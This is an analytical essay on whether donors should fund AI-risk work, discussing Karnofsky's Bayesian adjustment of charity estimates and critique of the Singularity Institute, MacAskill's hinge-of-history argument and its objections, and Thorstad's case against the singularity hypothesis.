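The result depends mostly on the two spreads. The next table shows the adjusted median cost of saving a life for other values of the spreads, with the same prior median and the same estimate of eight lives per dollar.

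| Spread of the estimate's error | Charities vary by a factor of 3 | Charities vary by a factor of 10 | Charities vary by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | $600 | $25 | $1 |
| Factor of 100 | $2,700 | $600 | $25 |
| Factor of 10,000 | $4,200 | $2,700 | $600 |
| Factor of 1,000,000 | $4,600 | $3,800 | $1,700 |

A factor of 10,000 is a very large error. If Salamon's four probabilities each had a tenfold spread, with independent errors, their product would have only a hundredfold spread. The adjusted cost would then be about $600 per life, still eight times better than nets. To justify a larger spread, a sceptic has to doubt the structure of the calculation as well as its inputs, for example because current research may be irrelevant to the AI that people eventually build. Karnofsky did doubt the structure, and his later criticism of the institute is largely about his reasons.

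The figure of $2,700 per life is a median, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average needs the mean, which is more favourable to the institute. A charity can be a thousand times better than the median but, if harm is left out, can't do worse than saving no lives. The mean number of lives saved per dollar is therefore about 12 times the median, or one life per $220. Most of that gap comes from the prior, though. A median of one life per $5,000 with a spread of ten already implies a mean of one life per $350, so a charity picked at random would look 14 times better than malaria nets before anyone had studied it, which few people who evaluate charities would believe.

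Choosing the prior by its mean is more sensible. If the mean is one life per $5,000, the adjusted mean is one life per $2,700, and the institute still looks almost twice as cost-effective as nets. But GiveWell selected nets because it thinks they do far more good than most charities. If the average charity saves one life per $50,000 and the prior uses that mean, the institute's adjusted mean is about one life per $23,000, and nets are clearly better. The adjustment therefore removes nearly all of the institute's apparent advantage, but whether it removes the last factor of two depends on a prior that nobody can measure.

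Karnofsky admitted this. He would not name a prior for charities, since he could not say whether to compare a charity with others of its kind, with all charities or with everything that people do to help others. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. He also trusted his informal objections more than the formula. He pointed out that if donors just followed the highest estimate, charities would have a strong incentive to publish impressive calculations and hide how their programmes performed.

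### Replies to the adjustment

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, said that he agreed with most of Karnofsky's argument and that his organisation already moved estimates towards a prior informally. But he thought Karnofsky had confused the aim of doing the most expected good, which is not very controversial, with bad ways of calculating it. Karnofsky doubted that they agreed as much as Ord claimed, because Giving What We Can still ranked charities largely by published estimates that it had not checked for errors.

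Amodei replied to Ord that Karnofsky's objection was a practical one. Maximising expected value may be the right goal in theory, but people who write down every probability and payoff often do worse than people who use rules of thumb, because the full calculation is too hard. This argument supports GiveWell's methods more than it helps a donor choose between bed nets and AI, because rules of thumb come from experience and nobody has experience of a singularity.

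David Barry, a commenter, showed how strongly the results depend on the prior's spread. He took a published figure of about $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described the best 5 per cent of them. If the middle 95 per cent of such charities differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life, compared with $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry thought that this explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, since both could accept the formula and still recommend different charities.

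A sceptical prior may also rule out real successes. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it in 1967. The campaign cost roughly $300 million, or perhaps $2 billion in today's money, so if it prevented only ten years of such deaths, it saved a life for about $100. Karnofsky's worked examples use a normal distribution on an ordinary scale. If one unit on that scale is a life per $5,000, smallpox eradication lies 50 units from the centre, and a donor with this prior could never have believed a rough forecast of it. On the log scale, about one charity in 20 would do as well. Even on that scale, only about one charity in half a million would save eight lives per dollar.

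The choice of scale matters for Pascal's mugging too. In Karnofsky's version, a claim of size X comes with an error of the same size, and the formula reduces it to X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 then counts for about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 for about 0.001, so a mugger who exaggerates only weakens his case. On the log scale with a fixed error, exaggeration still helps him a little. If Salamon had claimed eight million lives per dollar instead of eight, the adjusted median would have improved from one life per $2,700 to one per $1,200. A mugger who can name any number would eventually persuade the donor, unless the donor also trusts larger claims less. Ord made a related objection, that normal and log-normal distributions fit many ordinary cases but not this one.

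Karnofsky replied to another critic that his main point did not need a normal distribution. He also did not claim that the adjustment rules out every charity that works on existential risk. Better evidence can overcome a sceptical prior, and he gave particular weight to separate arguments that reach the same conclusion. A second estimate of eight lives per dollar, as rough as Salamon's but independent of it, would lower the adjusted median from $2,700 to about $1,500. The estimate based on 100 research papers is hardly independent, because it shares her assumptions that AI is likely to be dangerous and that research done now will help.

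### The 2012 assessment

Karnofsky had also been asking the institute's supporters what it had produced. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute. Tallinn valued its summits as a place to discuss AI risk and hoped for research that would make AI development safer, such as "tripwires" that shut a system down if it behaves unexpectedly. He granted that it was hard to say how much such tools were worth because nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was precisely his concern.

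Karnofsky (2012) gave his full assessment in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, published that May. He argued that the institute's main claims were wrong and badly defended, and that its work might make an AI catastrophe more likely.

The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are reliably good for humans. Karnofsky thought any powerful AI built to pursue such goals on its own would be extraordinarily dangerous, however carefully it was designed, because a single mistake in the theory could be fatal and nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

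Karnofsky proposed that people build tools instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and then drive the car. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to resemble Google Maps, at least at first, and thought that people could use such tools to study the dangers of agents before building any. In that case, Salamon's estimate of an 80 per cent chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone would be much too high.

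He also thought the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked. People would have to build a powerful agent before they had good tools, its power would have to grow too quickly for anyone to correct it, and a theory that a small group had developed years earlier would have to apply to whatever design succeeded. Each condition may be plausible alone, but all of them have to hold for the donation to matter. The last of Salamon's four inputs, the 30 per cent chance that current work is what saves everyone, covers most of these conditions.

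Karnofsky then turned to the organisation. GiveWell usually avoided personal criticism by keeping to standard criteria, but he felt he could not do so with a charity whose value depended so heavily on its staff's judgement. He found their arguments weak, saw few endorsements from impressive people outside their circle, and thought they did too little that could show them they were wrong. They seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he did not see achievements to support this. The criticism was well received on LessWrong, where the institute had many supporters. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, one of a series of posts for discussing each objection separately, called it excellent.

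Karnofsky rejected the view, held by some donors, that these objections didn't matter. Those donors thought that with everyone's life at stake, even a small chance that the institute was right would justify a gift. Karnofsky noted that the institute's own representatives also rejected this reasoning, and wanted people to support it only if it had strong arguments and worked effectively. His other objections explain why he disagreed with the donors. If a weak organisation might raise the risk of catastrophe, the small chance that it saves the world has to be weighed against a small chance that it helps to end it, and the size of the stakes does not show which chance is larger.

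Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft. Karnofsky quoted him as saying that he generally thought the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. This response improved Karnofsky's opinion of the institute. In a longer reply that summer, Muehlhauser described improvements in how the institute was run. He also argued that AI was the most important existential risk and that the institute compared well with other groups working on it.

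Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, responded to the proposal about tools by denying that a tool would be simple to build or safe by default. He argued that a driver can see at a glance whether a route is sensible, but nobody could check a superintelligent planner's scheme for curing cancer that easily. Its designers would have to make it identify the consequences people care about and explain them truthfully, which would take much the same theory that the institute was trying to develop. He also thought it unreasonable to fault the institute for not having written about tools, since they were only one of many proposals for safe AI.

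I think Yudkowsky made the better argument about whether tools are automatically safe, but his reply does not show that the institute's research would help.

 

Karnofsky was not persuaded by Muehlhauser either. He wrote that Muehlhauser had shown how valuable it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He thought the institute should be compared with charities in general, not just with others that worked on AI. He also disagreed with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should dominate all other aims for anyone who cares impartially about humankind.

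### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky's interest in large risks grew after 2012, when he began to look for causes beyond GiveWell's usual ones. This work became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that GiveWell set up with Good Ventures. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy (2014) published, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader group than existential risks because it includes disasters humanity would survive. He saw little point in drawing a sharp line between the two.

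In September 2016 he explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. When he first came across the argument about AI risk in 2007, he was troubled most that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons they didn't bother to explain, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. Then he got to know AI researchers better, saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the experts had no unstated rebuttal, because no established field had taken on the question.

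This was more a change in the prior than a new estimate of lives saved per dollar. An outsider should give little credence to an idea that experts have examined and dismissed, but if they have never examined it, their silence is weak evidence, and the neglect suggests that early donations could do an unusual amount of good. Karnofsky also reported that he now gave less weight to metrics and quick feedback when judging a project. His earlier emphasis on them had been one of his main reasons for doubting existential risk charities in 2010.

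He had also changed his mind about timelines, or had at least become willing to act on an estimate of them. In another 2016 essay he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A 10 per cent chance was enough for him to make AI a priority for Open Philanthropy, though it would be a poor basis for predicting that such AI would arrive in that time.

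Karnofsky had accepted that the cause deserved money, but his doubts about the institute lasted longer. It had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and appealed to donors again in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 while stating strong reservations about its research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years and promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory building advanced AI. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant, the largest of the three, made the world safer, so the question Karnofsky had put to the institute in 2012, whether a particular gift would reduce the risk or add to it, was no easier to answer.

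### Why one funder pays for both

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has never moved all its money to the cause with the highest estimate. Its website, which carried *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, listed global health and global catastrophic risks as separate portfolios, with AI in the second. Early in 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Coefficient Giving has announced that it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The two sums are not comparable totals, since the $40 million covers a single call for proposals and Coefficient Giving also funds other work on AI, but they show that it gives substantial amounts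 to both causes.

Karnofsky gave the reasons in *Worldview Diversification*, a December 2016 essay. A donor who counts future generations may find that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than anything else. A donor who distrusts such arguments, or cares mostly about people alive today, will prefer global health. Karnofsky found both positions plausible and knew of no reliable way to convert value under one into value under the other. He also expected diminishing returns, because a funder with billions of dollars soon uses up the best opportunities in a single field. A funder that is very unsure which worldview is right can do a lot of good by funding the best opportunities under each.

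Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, explains that staff still often use rough estimates to compare a grant's expected benefits with its costs, especially in global health. They also consider things that are hard to model, such as a grantee's leadership and track record. Karnofsky had judged the Singularity Institute on much the same grounds.

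A donor with $10,000 has less reason to split the money. His gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in either field, so diminishing returns hardly affect him. Uncertainty about worldviews still matters, but if he thinks singularity work is better in expectation even after a sceptical adjustment, he can give it everything and leave the balance between causes to larger funders. If he shares Karnofsky's 2012 doubts, he can fund bed nets instead.

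## MacAskill's argument that now is probably not the most influential time

MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he argued that people alive today are unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. He used this to support the view that impartial donors should generally invest their money and let later people spend it. If he is right, premise 5 is false for most donors. By 2025 he thought he had been partly wrong.

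### Reasons to wait

At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1 becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. MacAskill thinks longtermists in particular should take this seriously, because if civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries uses up almost none of its future. But everyone else gets richer too. If investments return one percentage point more than the world economy grows, a fund's share of the economy rises only sevenfold over those 200 years, which may be the more useful figure for a donor who wants to outbid others for influence over the future.

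Donors also learn over time. Suppose someone has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for her money, and a person living later would have an 80 per cent chance. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice is worth 0, she should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in expected value to pass the money on.

*When should an effective altruist donate?*, a book chapter by MacAskill, suggests that learning matters more than investment returns. Over 30 years, money grows by a factor of only 4.3 at 5 per cent a year, or about 7.5 at 7 per cent. At the time, he put the cost of saving a life at $3,500 with malaria nets and about $7 million with extra spending by the American government. A donor who learned about nets and switched to them from American programmes would do 2,000 times as much good per dollar. Nobody knows whether a discovery of that size is still to come, but he thinks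 one is plausible because research on the best ways to help is still young.

Waiting to give can do more good than giving now, even when opportunities are usually getting worse. MacAskill calls this strategy "watch then pounce". In one example, the best charity today does one unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a new charity appears that does two units, and if none appears, the best option loses 20 per cent of its value. After seven years, the donor has a 52 per cent chance of having found the better charity, so waiting does 1.04 units of good per dollar on average, slightly more than giving at once. But she should give now if she thinks that each year without a new charity brings more than about an 11 per cent chance of a singularity that would make her savings useless.

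### Reasons to give sooner

*When should an effective altruist donate?* also sets out the case for giving now. As the world gets richer, people solve more of their worst problems themselves, leaving donors fewer good opportunities. Average income rose from $5,410 to $15,500 in 25 years. New technology creates opportunities, but MacAskill guesses that growing wealth removes more than technology adds, since many of philanthropy's great successes, such as the contraceptive pill and the wheat varieties of the Green Revolution, happened decades ago.

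The case for giving now also depends on what other donors will do. If like-minded people are going to give much more in the future, a dollar does more good now than later. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to global health mainly for this reason.

A gift can also bring in new donors. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill co-founded, estimated that each dollar it received led to at least $6 for the charities it recommended. A stock market investment growing at 5 per cent a year would take more than 30 years to increase that much. The comparison holds only if the new donors support what the first donor would have supported. Such an organisation can also use only a limited amount of money.

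MacAskill rejects the argument that donors should hurry because gifts to the poor earn a return of their own. Studies have found that an iron roof, for example, saves its owner between 7 and 48 per cent of its cost each year, which can be far more than shares earn. But the family will not reinvest all its gains at the same rate, so the benefit spreads out until it grows only as fast as the world economy. Gifts made later would also bring a similar extra benefit, unless these returns are falling.

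Money saved to give later may also stop serving its purpose. Several readers raised this worry when MacAskill published an earlier version of his argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He replied that a small donor can expect a return of at least 2 per cent a year, and that the yearly chance of losing the fund, to theft or to successors with worse values, should be lower. One reader answered with the limited evidence on how long individuals keep their values, which suggested losses of 11 and 18 per cent a year in two groups. If a fund earned 5 per cent a year but had an 11 per cent yearly chance of being lost, its expected value would fall by about half in ten years.

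If there is a 2 per cent risk each year that the money stops doing what the donor wanted, $1 still becomes about $300 on average after two centuries, but there is a 98 per cent chance that it will have stopped by then. MacAskill thought that donors could improve on the historical record if they wrote down precise values, chose their successors carefully and spread the money across countries. The reader doubted that this would be enough, because religious orders and old charities had tried much the same.

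### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by its leverage, counting only the good that direct spending can do. He leaves out investment because otherwise earlier people could always claim credit for what later people did with their savings. On this definition, influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential.

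MacAskill then tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential ever, in a civilisation that will eventually contain an astronomical number of people. When the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", he had in mind the next few centuries. MacAskill chose a narrower period because a hinge a century away would be a reason to save rather than give now.

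Now could be the most influential time if either of two views of history is correct. The first is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, because it has weapons that could destroy it but not yet enough wisdom to control them. The second is that some technology will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values permanently. The argument for giving before a singularity usually relies on the second view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

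### The base-rate argument

If civilisation will last 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, then before looking at any evidence, a donor should put the chance that this century is the most influential at 1 in 10,000. To reach even odds, she needs evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it isn't. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. By a common standard, a Bayes factor of 100 is "decisive", and a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides about 3. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise the donor's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 per cent.

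MacAskill doubts that the case for either view is nearly strong enough. It consists of informal arguments about the future that few outside critics have examined in depth. He thinks it would be strange to give these arguments much more weight than a good trial, let alone thousands of times more.

He also finds the claim "fishy", meaning that it has a more likely explanation. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the pack probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, if a donor concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history, she may have made a mistake in her reasoning. Current events always seem important to the people living through them. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who more than 2,000 years ago urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

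*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* turns this into a rough calculation. If only one century in the past hundred would have seemed the most influential to the people living in it, the chance of a false alarm in any given century is 1 per cent, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 100. MacAskill considers one in a hundred generous, since the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars might all have looked decisive at the time.

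MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. He thinks the best evidence is economic growth, which can't continue at anything like today's rate. At just 2 per cent a year, output after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times the world's present output for every atom in the galaxy. If the most influential time has a 10 per cent chance of falling in a period of fast growth, it has at least a 10 per cent chance of falling within these 10,000 years. But if that chance is spread evenly over the 100 centuries, this century's chance is 1 in 1,000. In 2019 he put his own probability for this century between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called the range "very made-up".

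MacAskill pointed out that a probability that low might still justify a lot of work on existential risk, because the stakes are so large. His argument is therefore more relevant to premise 5 than to premise 4.

### Objections to the prior

Toby Ord objected on the forum that the argument depends mostly on the prior, and that a uniform prior is wrong. Extinction or a permanent fixing of values can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out later ones, and early centuries should get more of the probability. He suggested Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. But far more people are alive now than in most of the past. Measured in lives instead of years, the next century is about a twentieth as long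 as all of human history, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent. Evidence with a Bayes factor of only 3 would then raise it to 14 per cent.

MacAskill replied that the same rule would make the first person who ever lived 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for qualities like strength, where early events don't prevent a later record.

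A more serious problem is that Ord's rule fits the past badly, because it gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without a decisive event. A donor who can't choose between the two priors might give each half the weight and start from about 2.5 per cent, which is 250 times the uniform figure. But if she sets the weights before she looks at history, those uneventful centuries are strong evidence against Ord's prior. Ord conceded that this could reduce or remove the advantage of mixing the two. So there are good reasons to favour early centuries, but they don't establish a figure like 5 per cent.

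Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises a different objection, which is that the claim MacAskill tests assumes a vast future, while people who think the present is dangerous doubt that there will be one. Someone who knew that this was the hinge of history in MacAskill's sense would have no reason to try to prevent extinction, because they would already know that humanity survives.

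Allowing for a short future changes the prior a great deal. If N is the number of centuries left, the chance that this one is the most influential is the average of 1 ÷ N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last, and that civilisation otherwise lasts 10,000 centuries. The average is still about 9,000 centuries, but the prior is

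0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.10009,

or about 10 per cent.

William Kiely had made this point in the forum discussion. MacAskill admitted that he had averaged wrongly, but replied that it matters little who is most influential in a short history, and that longtermists should assume a long one. Kiely answered that people may now be able to turn a short future into a long one. That seems right, and it is what donors to AI safety hope to do. But the 10 per cent comes almost entirely from the possibility that everyone dies this century. It is a reason to think the last chance to give may come soon, but it does not show whether a gift would prevent the disaster.

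### The inductive argument

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that knowledge should keep improving, so people in the future will probably be able to do more good with a dollar than people can now. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, accepted slavery and torture, and had no idea how long humanity might last. If he had wanted to improve the distant future, he would have done better to leave his money to people today. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field after Parfit's 1984 book.

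Carl Shulman, a researcher who MacAskill says influenced his argument, disputed this history. Alan Turing, von Neumann and Good had discussed the possibility of very powerful AI by the 1960s, and scientists had worried about germ warfare for even longer. A donor looking for dangers to humanity could have found both and paid the first people to work on them. Shulman thought that founding a field does much more good per person than making an existing one 1 per cent larger, so 1960 may have been a better time to give than today. MacAskill conceded that his claim about what people could have known was too strong and "probably just wrong".

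Shulman also expected influence to fall as the population grows, because each person then controls a smaller share of the total. MacAskill said he should have included both this point and the chance that an earlier event settles everything, which he called "powerful arguments". But he added that a small population doesn't help people who have no idea what to do.

Mogensen argues that the distinction between spending and investing is too vague to support MacAskill's conclusion. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. A grant that trains ten AI safety researchers is also hard to classify, because it pays for work now and increases what people can do later. If it counts as an investment, a donor concerned about the singularity could accept MacAskill's whole argument and still make the grant today.

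Mogensen adds that the trend MacAskill describes does not show whether a donor should spend now or invest. Direct spending may do more good now than it did in 1600, but investing may have become more valuable at the same rate. If the two had always been equally good, the lesson from history would be that a donor can do either. To support waiting, MacAskill would have to show that people in the past usually did more good by investing. His example of 1600 suggests that investing was better then, but he does not make the comparison for later dates, and Shulman's account of 1960 suggests that direct spending was better that year.

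### If the only alternative is the next few decades

Gregory Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that the present only has to be compared with times a donor's money could reach, which excludes most of the 10,000 centuries. MacAskill agreed that this comparison is what matters for the decision, and considered the claim that now is the most influential time in the next thousand years. He still thought it unlikely, because humanity will probably remain on one planet and keep developing new technology for several centuries, so the next few should be about as influential as this one.

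That reply has little force against a donor who expects a singularity within 30 years, since she thinks the following centuries will be nothing like this one. Her choice is between this decade and the next three. If she starts by treating the four as equally likely to be the most influential, she needs far less evidence than before:

| Bayes factor | This century, out of 10,000 | This century, on Ord's 5% prior | This decade, out of four |
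|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.01% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 14% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 84% | 97% |

Evidence no stronger than that from a single modest trial is enough to bring her to even odds, so over this period the base-rate argument is almost no reason to wait.

The ordinary reasons to wait remain. If this decade is only slightly more influential than each of the next three, a donor should still invest, because her money will grow to 4.3 times its value in 30 years. If a singularity would make her savings useless, the chance of one during the wait must exceed 39 per cent to justify giving now rather than in ten years, and 77 per cent to justify giving now rather than in 30. If what people learn in the meantime would double the good that each dollar does, the thresholds are 69 and 88 per cent. A donor who expects a singularity soon can meet these thresholds without showing that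 she lives at the most important moment in a billion years, but she has to defend her timelines and her view of how fast people are learning.

She should also consider what other donors are doing. Shulman estimated in 2019 that effective altruists as a group, including people who had yet to join, were spending perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of their total resources a year, because the largest donors had invested most of their wealth and young people had yet to earn most of theirs. If she thinks the whole group should spend 3 per cent a year, she can move its rate closer to that by giving everything now. MacAskill agreed that the group was mostly investing, though he thought this was largely an accident, and said he favoured a mixture of spending and saving.

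Even a donor who is sure that a singularity is near may have reason to wait a little. If the crucial decisions will come in eight years, money may do the most good in the seventh year. MacAskill noted on the forum that a fall in influence is not enough to justify spending now if donors can still save for a later peak. He returned to the question in his 2026 advice to large donors.

### What MacAskill said in 2025

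In 2025 Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, asked MacAskill what he now thought of his scepticism about the hinge of history. The published transcript has the heading "wrong(ish)" for this part of the conversation. By then MacAskill was working almost entirely on preparing for advanced AI, and he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

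His first reason was the track record of two approaches to prediction. One was to take an "outside view", expecting broad trends to continue and doubting that any moment is special. The other was to take an "inside view", trying to understand how a particular process works. Since writing the article, he had informally compared predictions made with each. He thought that certain inside-view thinkers in his own community had been consistently right about the spread of COVID-19, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

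This bears on the base-rate argument, which assumed that people who believe they live at a crucial time have probably reasoned badly. If some of them reason well about new technology, a false alarm is less likely and their arguments should get a higher Bayes factor. But the test was weak, because a list drawn up from memory may leave out failures, and MacAskill said he wished he had done it more formally. He also said that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, did not share many of his new views.

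He also thought the evidence about AI itself had become much better. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability most needed for an intelligence explosion, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

His last reason was that investment in AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. This answers his own 2020 objection that fast growth doesn't distinguish the present from the next few centuries, because the rise in investment singles out particular years. A donor could check this against spending figures.

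These reasons weaken the base-rate argument much more than the inductive one. If AI speeds up research, people could learn more in the next five years than they otherwise would in several decades, and a donor who waited could know far more about which grants reduce the risk. Waiting would then be more attractive than MacAskill's original argument implied, if the donor could still spend the money before the outcome was settled.

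## Thorstad's case against relying on a singularity

MacAskill asked whether now is an unusually good time to spend money on the future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the singularity that would make it so is coming. He argues that AI self-improvement will probably slow down long before it causes a singularity. He also argues that preventing human extinction is worth far less than many longtermists believe, unless the danger later goes away. The first argument matters most to donors who would act only if a singularity were fairly likely, and the second to donors who would act on a tiny chance because they think the stakes are enormous.

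### What Thorstad denies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) sets three conditions for a singularity. The general intelligence of AI systems must grow through self-improvement, the growth must accelerate, and it must continue until AI is so far ahead of people that humanity's fate depends on how people deal with AI. He takes the size of this gap from supporters of the hypothesis such as Chalmers, who imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

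Even exponential growth may be too slow for this. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most supporters therefore expect hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

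A hyperbolic curve can fit past data well and still predict the future badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then the growth rate fell, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

Premise 1 requires only that AI greatly speed up technological and social change, which is a much weaker claim than that Chalmers's machine will exist. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind as contentious but worth serious consideration. In October 2025 he told the podcast Into AI Safety that he dislikes it when people respond to him by retreating to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, because they are changing the claim instead of defending it. That complaint is fair in a debate between philosophers,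 but a donor who thinks AI will fit fifty years of research into five can accept everything Thorstad says about the strong hypothesis and still hold premise 1.

### Why he expects self-improvement to slow down

Thorstad thinks a claim as unusual as a coming singularity should start with a low probability, though he doesn't give a number, and that supporters need many excellent reasons to raise it. The rest of his case is four reasons why growth usually slows.

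Thorstad's best-supported argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Moore's law is the observation that computer hardware doubles in capacity about every two years. It held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry did far more research to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. AI systems doing research might cope better than humans with the growing amount that a researcher has to know, but Thorstad argues that they too would have only the harder ideas left to find.

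Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason not to rely on a singularity. If nine-tenths of a process can run as fast as anyone likes but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Physical limits may also stop progress for longer. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Most of the forecasters Thorstad cites, who wrote between 2011 and 2020, expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it had already ended.

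His remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad doubts that anyone can explain what that would mean.

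This evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, because a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' level. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore doesn't show that progress is slow. Thorstad invites supporters to propose a better measure, and he is right that they need one.

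### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of AI could improve the next by at least as much as its designers had improved it. In support, he pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important.

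Thorstad replies that a single example from the start of computing can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement, when the easy discoveries are gone. He adds that Turing was unusually good at designing computers, which is different from being unusually intelligent. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has more detail. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI, which he calls optimization power, by the difficulty of each further improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

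rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion as intelligence rises, the growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom argues that recalcitrance might be low because people could copy a human brain into a computer and quickly simplify the copy, train AI on much more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue until AI was vastly superhuman. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

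Bostrom and Thorstad also disagree about whether recalcitrance has been falling or rising. Bostrom suggested that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance had been falling. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since a doubling of hardware came to need 18 times as much research. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

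Thorstad is right that doubling hardware has come to take more research effort, but his conclusion holds only if intelligence rises by about the same amount with each doubling. The last doubling in this record took 18 times as much research as the first but added more than a million times as many transistors, so recalcitrance per transistor fell enormously. The eighteenfold increase therefore does not settle the dispute without his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

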